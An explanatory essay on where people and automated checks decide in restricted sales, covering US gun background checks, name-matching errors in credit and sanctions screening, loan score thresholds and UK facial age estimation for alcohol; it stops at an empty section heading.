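# Human decisions and full automation in high-stakes sales and licensing

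## The steps of a restricted transaction and the places for a person in it

A restricted transaction is a sale, an authorisation or a licence that the law allows only for people who meet stated conditions. Examples in the United States include guns, prescription drugs, alcohol, loans and professional licences. People used to decide who met the conditions. A shop assistant compared a customer's face with a driving licence, a pharmacist read a prescription, and a bank officer interviewed a borrower. Computers now do much of this work, and in some trades they could do all of it. A person contributes different things at different steps of a transaction, so what buyers, sellers and the public lose by removing that person also differs by step.

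### One gun purchase in five steps

Buying a gun from a licensed dealer is a convenient example because the buyer and dealer record nearly every step on a form, the *Firearms Transaction Record*, which the trade calls the 4473. The form comes from the Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms and Explosives (ATF), the federal agency that enforces the gun laws. Ordering online changes little for now. According to Mother Jones' *A new Trump administration rule could transform gun sales* (2026), an online buyer generally still has to visit a licensed dealer to show identification, undergo a background check and collect the gun.

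To establish identity, the dealer has the buyer write down a name, address, birth date, height and weight, and show a government photo ID. The dealer compares the photo with the buyer's face and copies the ID's details onto the form. ATF's *Revising Non-Over-the-Counter Firearms Transaction Requirements* (2026), which proposes allowing fully remote sales within a state, describes identification at the counter as resting solely on a visual inspection of whatever the customer presents. Under the proposal, the dealer would make the same comparison over a video call, and an outside company would then verify the buyer's identity by its own procedure. ATF expects this to be more reliable than identification at the counter because of the technical standard the company would have to meet.

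The next step is to check eligibility. The buyer answers yes-or-no questions on subjects including felony convictions, pending charges, drug use, commitment to a mental institution and restraining orders. The dealer then sends the buyer's details to the National Instant Criminal Background Check System (NICS), which the FBI runs, and records the reply: proceed, delayed, denied or cancelled. An average of 91 percent of transactions got an instant reply from 2022 to 2024, according to ATF figures published with another proposed rule in the Federal Register (2026). The dealer receives only the reply, not the records behind it, and so has nothing to weigh at this point. The dealer can read the buyer's age off the document. Federal law sets the minimum at 18 for rifles and shotguns and 21 for handguns, although Mother Jones reports that the Justice Department decided in September 2026 to stop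 enforcing the handgun limit criminally.

The buyer must also state on the form whether they are the actual buyer, and whether they intend to pass the gun on in furtherance of a serious crime or to someone who may not have one. These questions address straw purchases, in which a person with a clean record buys a gun for someone who could not. Because databases don't record a buyer's intentions, the safeguards are the buyer's signed answers and the dealer. Under ATF's *§ 478.124 Firearms transaction record*, the federal regulation behind the form, the dealer signs only if they do not know, and have no reasonable cause to believe, that the law disqualifies the buyer, so a "proceed" from NICS does not complete the sale.

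Signs that might give a dealer cause include those of straw purchasing, identity fraud, intoxication and mental health crisis, according to Everytown (2026), a group that campaigns for stricter gun laws. Part of the gun trade agrees with Everytown here. *ATF's Skip-the-Counter Sales Proposal Divides Gun Industry* (Lickenbrock, 2026), an article on Everytown's news site, reports that hundreds of dealers filed objections to remote sales, and that the industry's trade association pointed to the safety consequences of losing the in-person meeting. Small shops also have a commercial motive to object, since ATF concedes that they may face more competition from larger retailers. The objections are evidence of what dealers believe they notice, but they don't measure how often dealers notice it.

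Handing over the gun takes a moment and is hard to undo. The dealer first signs a statement that includes the words "it is my belief that it is not unlawful for me to sell". If the handover is on a later day than the buyer's signature, the buyer certifies the answers again and the dealer checks the document again. The NICS check lapses 30 days after the dealer contacts NICS, and ATF proposes to extend that to two calendar months.

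Later review relies on the form. Dealers currently keep it until the business closes, though ATF is weighing a limit of 20 or 30 years, according to a law firm's alert, *ATF Announces Historic Firearms Regulatory Reform Package Emphasizing Modernization and Burden Reduction*. ATF inspects the forms and also uses them to trace crime guns. Over five years, ATF inspectors recorded 1,050 violations of the 30-day limit in 619 inspections, according to the Federal Register notice. These violations, along with others, contributed to 95 licence revocations, and another 237 dealers received warning conferences. ATF cites the figures as a reason to relax the limit. They also suggest that this kind of review is good at finding errors on the form, such as a late date, even years afterwards, though it cannot detect behaviour the form doesn't record, such as a buyer repeatedly glancing at a man by the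 door.

### Looking up, estimating and judging

Searching for a conviction and guessing at someone's intentions are different kinds of work, even though both end with a ticked box on a form.

Database verification means checking a claim about a person against a record that is either right or wrong. For example, NICS searches for a felony conviction. A court either convicted the person or did not, and someone can in principle correct a mistaken record.

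Algorithmic judgement uses patterns in data to estimate something that no record states. A bank's software might give a card payment a fraud score of 0.93 out of 1 because the amount, the hour and the shop resemble those of earlier frauds. Nobody can look up whether 0.93 was the correct score; the payment will turn out to be either fraudulent or honest. The bank also has to choose a threshold, the score above which the system stops, flags or refuses a transaction. If it chooses 0.9 rather than 0.95, it accepts stopping more honest customers in order to catch more thieves.

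In open human judgement, a person decides without a record to consult or a fixed list of things to check. A gun dealer uses it when refusing a sale because the customer's companion chose the gun and produced the cash. The same dealer might refuse another sale for a reason that no rule-writer had thought of.

The same legal condition can be checked in any of these ways. A shop that must not sell beer to minors can look up a birth date, have a camera estimate age from a face, or let the cashier judge whether a customer looks nervous.

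### Before, after or without a person

An arrangement has a human in the loop when the transaction cannot be completed until a person acts. In review after the fact, the system acts first and a person checks some or all cases later. Under full automation, no person acts on the individual case at any stage.

The gun sale contains all of these. An instant NICS reply leaves no time for anyone to study the case, so a machine effectively does that part alone. The dealer must still sign before the sale can go through, and ATF inspectors review some of the paperwork months or years later. Whether gun sales are "automated" therefore depends on which step is meant.

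A person in the loop may also override the system by deciding against its recommendation. A gun dealer may refuse a sale after a "proceed" but cannot lawfully make one after a "denied", which means that it would be illegal for the buyer to receive a gun.

A seller can get a case wrong by allowing a transaction it should have refused (a false release) or by refusing one it should have allowed (a false refusal). Form 4473 has fields that address both errors. One box records a "denied" response that arrives after the dealer has released the gun, which can happen because a dealer may, where state law permits, release the gun if NICS has not settled the case within three business days. The form also has optional spaces for a social security number, which makes NICS less likely to mistake the buyer for a felon, and for the number that the FBI gives to people in its Voluntary Appeal File.

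A false refusal always harms the customer, who immediately goes without the gun, painkillers or mortgage. Who is harmed by a false release depends on the goods. A lender that releases money to someone who cannot repay takes the loss itself, so it has its own reason to be careful. A dealer who sells a gun to someone who means to use it on a neighbour earns a margin on the sale, while the harm falls on the neighbour, who had no part in it. The law therefore has to give the dealer a reason to be careful. A wrongly refused customer also knows about the refusal and can complain the same afternoon, whereas a false release may not come to light for years, if ever.

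### What makes someone accountable

Penalties can only apply to a person who had some real part in the decision. Accountability for a restricted transaction requires an identifiable party who had the information to decide otherwise, had the power to refuse, left a record, and faces consequences for a wrong decision. A signature does not necessarily prove all four, although people often treat it as proof.

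A clerk signs for each shipment of controlled drugs on a screen that shows only an order number. The lorry leaves whether or not the clerk signs, and nobody penalises a wrong signature.

The clerk has left a record. The information, the power and the consequences are all missing.

A gun dealer does much better. The dealer can see the document, the answers and the customer, and can refuse to sign. The form stays on file. ATF can revoke the dealer's licence, and certain violations of federal gun law carry up to 15 years in prison. The weak spot is information about the customer's intent, which the dealer may have to judge from little more than a few minutes' impression.

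The conditions also depend on one another. For example, a record written by a machine could weaken the consequences for a buyer who lies. According to the Federal Register notice, ATF used to tell dealers that they could not use software that fills in forms, because prosecutors might struggle to convict a buyer over a false statement that the buyer had not personally entered. ATF now proposes to let software fill in details such as name and address, provided that the person can see, correct and certify them. The person would still have to provide the signatures, certifications and answers about disqualifying facts.

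The same proposal would drop a separate certification that the dealer does not know or have reason to believe that the buyer plans to pass the gun to a prohibited person or use it in a serious crime. ATF calls this redundant because the dealer still certifies that the sale is not unlawful. That may well be right as a matter of legal duty, but a dealer who signs a statement about the buyer's intent has at least had to read the question, which signing a general statement about lawfulness doesn't ensure.

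### Links and correctors

A human was involved in the drug shipment, but knowing that tells us almost nothing. In *Humanwashing*, Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026) make the same criticism of the phrase "human in the loop" in general. They want to know who is involved, where that person is in the process, what they can see, when they can intervene, and whether intervening has any effect. They would also prefer to drop the loop metaphor. It fits a robot's controls, which take in signals from sensors and send instructions back out, but a system that approves or refuses people has no such return path.

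Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, define a person as "in the loop" if the process cannot produce a decision without that person's contribution. A person is "on the loop" if the process produces decisions by default and the person can prevent, change or override them. Baum and Laux compare the first role to a gate and the second to a switch; plainer names are "link" and "corrector". They hold that the two roles differ in kind, whereas older scales of automation put a machine that acts once a human approves right next to one that gives the human a short time to veto, as if the second were only a little more automated. For example, if a link goes to lunch, cases wait in a queue, but if a corrector does, they all go through.

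A compulsory sign-off therefore makes someone a link, however little thought they give it. Someone who clicks "approve" on every case is necessary to the process but oversees nothing. This is nominal review, or rubber-stamping, meaning human review that exists on paper but does not change outcomes. A corrector whom the process does not need may protect people better, if they have the information, capacity and authority to step in.

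Correctors differ in when they can act. Baum and Laux's test is whether a correction can arrive before the decision takes effect, however long the delay. Federal law already permits remote gun sales to some buyers who are exempt from the NICS check. In these sales, the dealer must notify the chief law enforcement officer where the buyer lives and then wait at least seven days. The officer does not have to approve the sale, but an officer who knows that the buyer is disqualified has a week to tell the dealer, who then cannot lawfully sign. The officer is therefore a slow corrector of the sale itself, while an ATF inspector can correct only the dealer's future sales. The person who sets a bank's fraud threshold can also correct only future decisions. That person never sees an individual payment but influences all of them, which Baum and Laux count as correction only if the person can go back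 and adjust the setting in light of the results.

One person can hold both roles, as the gun dealer does, who carries out every sale and is also supposed to catch what NICS missed. Baum and Laux warn that someone who helps to run a process is badly placed to oversee it, partly because of conflicting interests and partly because of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output with less checking than the evidence warrants. A dealer who has seen "proceed" several thousand times has little reason to expect the next one to be wrong. Baum and Laux suggest designing the system to bring disagreements to the person's attention, or putting an independent overseer at another level of the organisation. In the gun trade the independent overseer is the ATF inspector, who arrives long after the sale.

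## Checking a buyer against a database

NICS processed 25.05 million checks in 2025, according to Beautiful Public Data's *U.S. Firearm Background Checks Declined for Fifth Straight Year in 2025* (2026). That is far too many for an examiner to study each one, so FBI staff spend their time on the cases that a computer search does not resolve.

### From the buyer's form to an answer

The dealer starts the check by phone or online. They provide the buyer's name, sex, race, date and place of birth, state of residence, height, weight, and eye and hair colour, according to the Department of Justice's *Bipartisan Safer Communities Act of 2022 and Consolidated Appropriations Act of 2022* (2024), a proposal to update the NICS rules.

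NICS then searches three databases. The National Crime Information Center contains active warrants and protection orders. The Interstate Identification Index contains criminal histories, which cover arrests, charges and court outcomes. The NICS Indices exist mainly for gun checks. Federal, state, local and tribal agencies use them to list people whom the law bars from having a gun.

In 19 states, a state or local agency runs some or all of the checks instead of the FBI. These agencies search the same federal databases and often their own. State databases typically include records of warrants, restraining orders and final court outcomes that are incomplete in the FBI's databases, according to *NICS Reporting Procedures*, a guide from the gun-control group Giffords. The FBI's count of denials leaves out the decisions these states make.

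The search returns "denied" if it finds a disqualifying record and "delayed" if it finds something that might disqualify the buyer and needs review by a person. "Proceed" means only that the search found no disqualifying record, so a buyer whose conviction never reached the databases gets the same answer as a buyer with no conviction. A Federal Register (2024) notice explains that the dealer also receives a transaction number and, for a delay, the date from which federal law allows the sale even if the review is unfinished.

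### The examiner's three days

A delayed case goes to a NICS examiner, who has to decide whether the record belongs to the buyer and, if so, whether it disqualifies them. The second question can depend on the laws of several states. The Department of Justice gives the example of a South Dakota resident with a felony-level conviction from Washington who wants to buy a rifle in Iowa, where the examiner has to consider the laws of all three.

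In another of its examples, the buyer is 20 and was found delinquent in juvenile court at 17 for something that would have been a felony in an adult. If the state does not treat that finding as a conviction, it does not disqualify the buyer under the federal ban on felons. But the same record does disqualify the buyer if the state separately imposes a ten-year gun ban on people with such findings. A computer could apply these rules if someone had written all of them down correctly and kept them current, but that would take considerable work.

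Often a buyer's record shows a felony arrest but no outcome, so the examiner can't tell whether the buyer was convicted or the prosecutor dropped the case. The outcome is in a courthouse file rather than the federal databases, so the examiner has to contact the court, the police or the prosecutor and wait for a reply.

If the examiner hasn't given an answer within three business days, the dealer may release the gun, though some states require a longer wait and some dealers choose one. The day of the check doesn't count, nor do weekends and state holidays, so a buyer whose check starts on a Thursday can have the gun the following Wednesday. Gun-control groups call a sale made without an answer a "default proceed".

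The three-day limit lets a dealer complete a sale when the government has not determined whether the buyer is eligible. Without the limit, a county clerk who never answered a records request could block a lawful purchase indefinitely, but with it, the clerk's silence can let a prohibited buyer get a gun. After three days, the sale no longer needs the examiner's approval. The examiner can still find the buyer ineligible, but if the dealer has already handed over the gun, ATF agents have to retrieve it.

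The examiner keeps working on the case after the three days. An unresolved check leaves the examiner's queue after 30 days, and NICS purges its records after 88 days to stay within a 90-day limit, according to Giffords' *Retaining Records of Default Proceeds* (2020). If the examiner finds a disqualifying record before then, the FBI asks the dealer whether the buyer has the gun and, if so, notifies ATF.

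In 2022, Congress added a longer inquiry for buyers under 21. Besides searching the three databases, NICS sends requests to the state's criminal history or juvenile justice office, the state office that keeps mental health adjudications, and the local police where the buyer lives. If there is cause to look further into a possible juvenile record, the dealer must wait up to ten business days from the start of the check instead of three. The Department of Justice interprets the law to mean that an agency's failure to reply counts as cause, because otherwise a slow agency would defeat the purpose of the requests. If every agency replies quickly and has nothing to report, the sale can go ahead sooner. This part of the law expires in September 2032.

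NICS has sent most of these requests by automatic email since January 2023, which makes them easy to send, but getting an answer is harder. FBI specialists estimate that more than half of the states and territories have laws against sharing juvenile justice records, juvenile mental health records or both. The Department of Justice therefore proposed a new response to dealers, "No Known Prohibitors", for cases in which the search finds nothing but at least one agency could not or did not reply. It considered "proceed" inaccurate for such cases. The new response would tell the dealer that part of the search had gone unanswered, although federal law would still allow the sale.

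### Two readings of the same year

People arguing over the three-day rule have mostly used figures from 2019. That year, NICS failed to resolve 261,312 checks within three business days, and the FBI sent ATF 2,898 cases in which a disqualified buyer had already received the gun.

The gun industry's trade association, the National Shooting Sports Foundation (NSSF), sees these figures as proof that the system works. Its *Delayed NICS Transfers & the Fallacy of the "Charleston Loophole"* notes that 89.44 percent of checks got an immediate answer and that the 2,898 cases were 0.01 percent of all NICS checks that year. It also argues that nobody has shown that guns released after a delay are more likely to end up with criminals. The NSSF would rather improve the records than make buyers wait longer.

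Giffords counts at least 2,989 disqualified buyers who got guns through the rule in 2019, and stresses that nobody knows how many others there were. (The NSSF gives a different figure, also citing FBI data, and one of them has probably swapped two digits.) In 2018, NICS purged 201,323 checks it had never resolved. Giffords wants the FBI to keep such records until it resolves the checks. Everytown Research's *More than 200,000 background checks take longer than three business days* counts 1,421,928 checks that ran past the limit from 2015 to 2019.

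The NSSF calculated its 0.01 percent correctly, but it divided by all 28.4 million NICS checks, including those for gun permits and those that the states handled themselves. A dealer can release a gun by default only while a check is open, so the 261,312 open checks are a better denominator, which gives 1.1 percent. Even that is a minimum, because some of those buyers never collected a gun and NICS purged many of the cases before they were resolved.

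Other figures in the NSSF's fact sheet are inconsistent. A summary box says NICS resolves 88 percent of delayed checks within three business days, but the text gives 79 percent for that period and 88 percent only after five days. The fact sheet also claims that 0.7 percent of delayed checks in 2019 were never resolved. If about a tenth of the 28.4 million checks were delayed, 0.7 percent of those would be roughly 20,000, a tenth of the number NICS had purged the year before. However, 0.7 percent of *all* checks is about 199,000, so the NSSF may have applied a correct percentage to the wrong group.

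Giffords' figures also have a weakness, because an unresolved check does not mean the buyer is dangerous. Giffords accepts that many of these buyers would have passed and that some gave up on the purchase. The NSSF puts the share of late cases that end in a denial at 12 percent, lower than for delays that NICS settles sooner, so roughly seven in eight buyers whose late cases NICS resolves turn out to be eligible. An open case is still far more likely to involve a disqualified buyer than an ordinary check is, since NICS denied well under 1 percent of all checks in 2019 by the NSSF's own count.

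The share of immediate answers has since risen slightly, to an average of 91 percent for 2022 to 2024, according to ATF, but possible retrievals have also risen. The FBI's *National Instant Criminal Background Check System (NICS) Denials Report* (2024) counts 116,587 denials in 2023, of which 3,139 potentially involved a gun that the buyer already had. ATF sent 2,128 retrieval cases to its field offices that year, including some from states that run their own checks. Giffords notes that it is unclear how often ATF recovers the gun.

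Members of Congress keep proposing changes to the rule. A 2019 bill would have extended the wait from three business days to several weeks, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Gun Control*. In June 2025, James Clyburn of South Carolina and other House members introduced *H.R. 3868* (2025), which would strengthen the checks a dealer must complete before handing over a gun. As two mass shootings show, more time would help only if someone is looking for the missing fact and can still find it.

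### When the record is missing

In April 2015, a 21-year-old man tried to buy a handgun from a dealer in South Carolina. NICS found a recent drug arrest and delayed the sale. Police in Columbia had arrested him, and their report noted that he had admitted possessing drugs. According to the FBI, that admission would have been enough to deny the sale.

The examiner never saw the report, because the arrest record wrongly named the county sheriff's office as the arresting agency. The sheriff's office told the examiner to try the Columbia police. The examiner didn't find the Columbia police on a contact sheet for the county and instead asked the police in West Columbia, a different town, who had no report. After three business days, the dealer released the gun. About two months later, the buyer used it to kill nine people at the Emanuel AME Church in Charleston.

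The examiner was therefore doing the right job and had a good lead, but ran out of time after a clerical error and a bad contact list. A longer wait might have helped, but only if the examiner had used it to try the right police department. Access to more records might also have helped. At the time, NICS examiners did not search N-DEx, a national store of local police reports. According to Giffords, their use of it was the only relevant change to the system in the five years after the shooting. The longer inquiry for young buyers would have made no difference, because the man had turned 21 that month.

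In 2012 an Air Force court martial convicted a serviceman of assaulting his wife and her infant son, which disqualified him from having a gun. The Air Force should have sent his fingerprints and the outcome of the case to the FBI, but it sent neither. When he later bought guns from licensed dealers, nobody had a lead to follow, and the NICS checks came back "proceed". In November 2017 he killed 26 people, counting an unborn child, at the Baptist church in Sutherland Springs, Texas. The Defense Department's inspector general found in 2018 that Air Force staff had missed four opportunities to submit the fingerprints and two to submit the outcome.

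An examiner gets involved only when the search finds something. In the Charleston case, an incomplete record at least caused a delay, but in the Texas case the record was missing entirely, which looked the same as a clean history. FBI reviewers could have caught the problem only by investigating buyers they had no reason to suspect. Someone at an Air Force base could have prevented the false release years before the sale.

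In 2021 the federal government agreed to pay $88 million to the survivors of the Charleston shooting and the families of the dead. In the Texas case, a federal judge found the government 60 percent responsible for the shooting and ordered it to pay more than $230 million. The government appealed, and in 2023 it settled for $144.5 million. The Texas families could bring their claim because they could trace the failure to the Air Force, which had not sent a record about the gunman that the law required it to send.

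Congress responded to Sutherland Springs with the Fix NICS Act of March 2018. Federal agencies must now certify twice a year whether they are sending NICS the records they should, and must follow four-year plans with yearly targets. The gun industry supported this approach. NSSF's *FixNICS Campaign* (2025) states that "a background check is only as good as the records in the database". States must also make plans, but their reporting to NICS remains largely voluntary. Giffords describes records on domestic violence and mental health as badly underreported, partly because some agencies don't know they should send them.

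A compliance report by the Department of Justice (2025) covers three half-year periods from January 2022 to June 2023. In each period, the Defense Department, the parent of the Air Force, certified that it was *not* in compliance. It sent more than 16,000 records each time, but explained that it relied on data from its component organisations and could not rule out small discrepancies. The same report finds every agency with a plan, including the Defense Department, in full or substantial compliance with that plan's targets. The department's admission seems more useful than this finding because, after Sutherland Springs, a department that knows it cannot vouch for every record is better placed than one that assumes it can.

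### When the record belongs to someone else

A lookup can also match an accurate record to the wrong person. In 2011, Sergio Ramirez went to buy a car in California with his wife. The dealer ran a credit check through TransUnion, one of the large American credit bureaus. The report included an alert that his name matched one on the Treasury's sanctions list, which covers terrorists, drug traffickers and others with whom Americans may not do business. A salesman told Ramirez that the dealership would not sell to him because he was on a "terrorist list", so his wife bought the car instead.

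TransUnion's software had compared only first and last names, even though credit bureaus routinely collect birth dates. The company had reason to know that names alone were not enough. In an earlier case, a jury had found against it after it flagged a woman named Sandra Cortez because the list included a Sandra Cortes Quintero, who was 27 years younger.

Ramirez sued on behalf of 8,185 people with the same kind of alert in their files. A jury found that TransUnion had failed to follow reasonable procedures to make its files accurate. In *TransUnion LLC v. Ramirez* (2021), the Supreme Court let that claim stand only for the 1,853 people whose reports TransUnion had sent to businesses. The majority reasoned that the others had suffered no concrete harm because nobody outside TransUnion had seen the alert. Justice Thomas observed in dissent that TransUnion could not confirm that a single alert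 it had sold was accurate.

Matching by name alone can produce mostly false alerts, which is why also checking birth dates helps so much. In a hypothetical case, a lender screens one million applicants, 20 of whom are on the list. If one in 2,000 innocent applicants shares a first and last name with someone on the list, name matching flags about 500 innocent people along with those 20. About 96 percent of the 520 alerts are then wrong.

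Now the lender also compares birth dates. If adult applicants' birth dates are spread evenly over 50 years, an innocent namesake has a 1 in 50 chance of sharing the listed person's birth year and about a 1 in 18,250 chance of sharing the exact date. Checking the year reduces the 500 false matches to 10, and checking the full date reduces them to 0.03, which is one false match in about 36 million applicants.

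However, a search that requires an exact match can miss listed people, because sanctions lists often have vague or wrong birth dates. Suppose the list has the right year but the wrong day for two of the 20 listed applicants. A rule that requires the full date to match will let both through.

| What the lender compares | Innocent people flagged | Listed people caught (of 20) |
|---|---|---|
| First and last name | 500 | 20 |
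| Name and year of birth | 10 | 20 |
| Name and full date of birth | 0.03 | 18 |

The lender can do better by combining the rules. The software clears the 490 namesakes with a different birth year and stops the 18 people who match exactly. That leaves about 12 applicants whose name and birth year match but whose day does not. A member of staff can compare middle names, addresses and places of birth for 12 people in a morning, but nobody could do that carefully for 520. Real names cluster by generation, so a birth date would help somewhat less in practice than it does here, but the improvement would still be very large.

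NICS already uses the full date of birth and still gets some matches wrong, because criminal records cover far more people than a sanctions list. If 36,500 adults share a name and their births are spread evenly over 50 years, about two of them will have been born on any given day. If one has a felony conviction, the check may flag the other whenever he tries to buy a gun. Height and eye colour may distinguish the two, but fingerprints are much more reliable.

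### Tracing and correcting an error

Buyers who believe that NICS wrongly denied them can challenge the decision. The FBI received 22,615 challenges in 2023. By the end of the year, it had overturned 6,263 of the challenged denials (28 percent), upheld 55 percent and not yet decided the rest. The reversals equal about 5 percent of the year's denials, though some may relate to denials from earlier years. Wrongful denials could well be more common than that, since some wrongly denied buyers may not appeal.

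The FBI sorts the reversals by cause. In 1,981 cases the record belonged to someone else, and fingerprints settled most of these. In another 2,070, the criminal history had a missing or inaccurate outcome, usually because of a state record. Entries in the NICS Indices accounted for 1,050, and the FBI's own wrong decisions on checks accounted for 525. Some of the remaining denials were reversed because a state had restored the buyer's gun rights.

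These causes correspond closely to the examiner's work, which is to decide whether two records describe the same person, find out how an old case ended, and work out which state's law applies. On appeal, a buyer often helps complete one of these tasks by supplying fingerprints or a court document. None of them requires judging whether the buyer seems trustworthy, and two competent examiners with the same documents should nearly always agree.

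Someone can also explain and correct the error, because there is a specific record, an agency that supplied it and a fact that would show it to be wrong, whereas a risk score may have no single faulty part. When a county court adds the missing acquittal, it fixes the problem for every later check too. A buyer whose details keep matching someone else's record can join the FBI's Voluntary Appeal File, which NICS consults to avoid repeating the mistake.

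False refusals are much easier to trace than false releases. The FBI keeps records of denials indefinitely, but it must destroy an approved buyer's identifying details within 24 hours. Congress made this rule to prevent NICS from becoming a register of gun owners. If a check is never resolved, the FBI destroys the buyer's details within three months. The dealer's form remains, and ATF requires a dealer who releases a gun without an answer to note on it that none came. The false releases in the Sutherland Springs case came to light because the buyer killed people, and investigators could establish the cause because the Air Force still had its own file on the conviction it had never reported.

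## How algorithmic judgement differs from a lookup

A NICS examiner who needs to know how an old felony charge ended can get the answer from a courthouse, if the clerk replies in time. No one can look up whether a borrower will repay next year or whether a gun buyer plans to hurt someone, so a machine has to estimate the answer, usually as a number.

### How a score is made and used

Suppose a lender has records of 200,000 past loans and knows which borrowers defaulted. It also has the facts it knew on the day of each application, such as income, existing debts and missed payments. The lender's analysts fit a model to these past cases by having a computer search for the weight on each of these inputs that would best have separated the defaulters from everyone else. When a new applicant fills in the form, the model combines her inputs using those weights and produces a probability of default,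 say 0.08. If the model is sound, about 8 in 100 applicants with that score will default, but nobody knows whether she will be one of them.

The lender still has to choose a threshold. Suppose it earns $500 on a loan that the borrower repays and loses $4,500 on one that ends in default. If *p* is the probability of default, the lender breaks even when 500 × (1 − *p*) = 4,500 × *p*, or *p* = 0.10. So it should approve the applicant at 0.08 and refuse one at 0.12. If a default cost $9,500 instead, the break-even point would fall to 0.05 and the lender would refuse the first applicant too, although nothing about her or the model had changed.

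The lender bears both costs, so it can work out its threshold from its own accounts. A threshold that maximised a gun dealer's profit would be too lenient, because it would leave out the harm to other people.

Finally, the seller decides what happens when a score is above the threshold. The result might be a refusal, a request for another document or a call to a member of staff, and these affect the customer very differently. Producing the score can itself be an automated decision if lenders rely on it heavily, as the EU's highest court held in a case about the German credit bureau SCHUFA.

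### Two ways to check the age of someone buying wine

Shops and pubs in England and Wales must ask for ID from anyone who looks under 18, or under a higher age that the business chooses. The ID used to need a photograph, a date of birth and either a hologram or an ultraviolet feature, which in practice meant a physical document, as the law firm TLT explains in *Digital age verification now in force* (2026). On 15 September 2026, an amendment to the mandatory licensing conditions let businesses accept digital proof of age, though customers can still use a passport or driving licence.

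At the till, the customer might tap a phone against a reader or show a QR code for staff to scan. The staff member's device then confirms that the customer has passed the check, according to the Home Office's *New rules pave the way for businesses to adopt digital proof*. The shop learns that the customer is at least 18 without needing her name or address.

The government's Office for Digital Identities and Attributes (OfDIA) sets out the requirements behind that confirmation in *How can a business be confident that a digital proof of age* (2026). The first rule is that staff must not rely on looking at the customer's phone, because convincing fakes are easy to make. A verification service on a government register must use software to check the proof. A registered provider must also have verified the customer's identity to at least a "medium level of confidence", a standard set in government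 guidance. Finally, the proof must belong to the person presenting it, which OfDIA calls "binding".

A date of birth is a clear fact, but binding, the link between a proof of age and the person presenting it, is a matter of degree. For example, a 16-year-old might borrow her older sister's phone. One service might deal with this by sending a photo to the till for the cashier to compare with the customer. Another might use software to compare the customer's face with an image captured when the proof was set up. Face-matching software typically produces a similarity score and applies a threshold to it, so what looks like a lookup can depend on algorithmic judgement. OfDIA lets providers choose the method but expects them to show that it is robust against impersonation.

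A camera can also estimate a customer's age without a document. Biometric Update's *Retailers build age checks into checkout systems* describes two Scottish shops where tills with MHouse software now use MyCheckr, Innovative Technology's facial age estimation product. If the estimate is under 25, the till pauses the sale until the shopper shows ID or a manager overrides the hold. OfDIA's *How digital verification services can be used to support alcohol purchases* (2026) rules out age estimation for alcohol sales in England and Wales, "even for testing purposes".

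Digital proof of age will take a while to reach most tills. Henderson Technology, which makes till software, plans to start a pilot on 1 December 2026 at 18 Roadchef sites and five Gill Marsh petrol stations. The register already listed 46 providers when the law changed, but most premises lacked the training, partners and equipment to use them, according to Biometric Update's *UK pubs can legally accept digital ID for age assurance*. Some premises also have a licence that lists the only acceptable forms of ID, and TLT warns that they may need to have it varied before accepting digital proof.

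Shops may use digital proof of age at self-service checkouts, but OfDIA states that the checkouts must not be completely unsupervised. The seller still has to refuse drunk customers and prevent adults from buying alcohol for children, and a date of birth doesn't help with either task.

### Why the threshold is 25 when the limit is 18

The main independent tests of facial age estimation come from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which runs companies' algorithms on photographs of people whose ages it knows. Its report *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation* (Hanaoka, Ngan and colleagues, 2024, updated August 2025) gives results for 33 algorithms. On portraits taken in immigration offices, the best algorithm's estimates for 18- to 24-year-olds were off by 2.2 years on average, and the worst algorithm's by 5.9.

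Even an average error of 2.2 years makes 18 a poor threshold. If estimates for people aged 17 and a half followed a bell curve around their true age with that average error, more than four in ten would come out at 18 or over. With a threshold of 25, about 0.3 percent would pass. Regula's algorithm, which has the 2.2-year error, let through 2.4 percent of 17-year-olds at that threshold. The comparison is rough, but it suggests that large overestimates are more common than the average error implies. Hanaoka and colleagues caution against using average error to judge an age check, because it doesn't measure how often large overestimates occur.

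Many shops and pubs already had a buffer of this kind for their staff, who also have to guess ages. Under the Challenge 25 policy, staff ask anyone who looks under 25 for ID. NIST tests the automated version, in which a customer passes if the estimate is 25 or more and otherwise has to prove their age another way. The table gives results for four of the algorithms at thresholds of 25 and 28.

| Algorithm (version) | 17-year-olds passed at 25 | 17-year-olds passed at 28 | 20-year-olds passed at 25 |
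|---|---|---|---|
| Idemia (002) | 1.9% | 0.7% | 10.2% |
| Yoti (003) | 6.7% | 1.9% | 24.2% |
| Dermalog (002) | 15.2% | 4.1% | 32.2% |
| Hangzhuo AIlu (001) | 52.2% | 26.3% | 71.7% |

Where the legal age is 18, every 17-year-old who passes is a potential false release. The last column shows the burden the buffer puts on 20-year-olds, who may legally buy wine but have to show ID if they don't pass. With Yoti's algorithm, about three in four of them don't pass at a threshold of 25, and more than nine in ten don't at 28. This is tolerable if they have ID with them, but a shop that refused them without letting them show it would turn away most of its customers of that age.

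The technology is improving, though perhaps slowly among the best algorithms. According to Biometric Update's *NIST biometric age estimation update show demographic, accuracy gains*, a newer Dermalog algorithm had the lowest Challenge 25 false positive rate in NIST's results of 15 May 2026, at 1.7 percent, plus or minus 1.0 percentage point. If that figure is for 17-year-olds, the margin of error is too wide to show an improvement on Idemia's 1.9 percent nine months earlier.

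The averages also hide large differences between groups. At a threshold of 25, Yoti's algorithm passed 5.6 percent of girls aged 14 to 17 but 0.8 percent of boys. An algorithm from Innovatrics passed 17 percent of 17-year-old girls born in East Africa and 1.4 percent of those born in East Asia. The Dermalog version in the table did worst with girls born in Eastern Europe, passing 31 percent of them. No single adjustment would fix all three, and a shop that sets one threshold for everyone in effect checks some groups more strictly than others.

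Image quality also affects accuracy. Yoti's average error for 18- to 24-year-olds rose from 3.3 years on the office portraits to 4.3 on border photographs, which officers take with a webcam. NIST notes that the border photographs often have poor lighting and show heads turned away from the camera. Images from a camera on a shop till may well be more like these than the office portraits. The evaluation also leaves out make-up and disguises, which minors trying to buy alcohol have reason to use.

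Even so, Patrick Grother of NIST has said that age estimation could be as effective as checking the date of birth on an ID document, according to Biometric Update's *Biometric age estimation graduates with high marks from NIST, ACCS*. He may be right about customers as a whole, since most are well over 25 and a fake or borrowed document can fool a cashier. The claim is harder to accept for 17-year-olds, whom the check most needs to stop.

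Vendors' own figures tend not to measure how many underage customers get through. Scandit, a company that sells age checks for self-service checkouts, claims that its product takes under 10 seconds and resolves 80 percent of checks automatically, according to Biometric Update's *Scandit launches biometric age verification, estimation for retail self-checkouts*. That would save staff time, but it doesn't show that the checks are accurate, because a system that passed every customer would resolve 100 percent of them automatically. Innovative Technology claims that its system has reduced disputes at the till, but that doesn't show how many teenagers got through either.

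### What happens when each method is wrong

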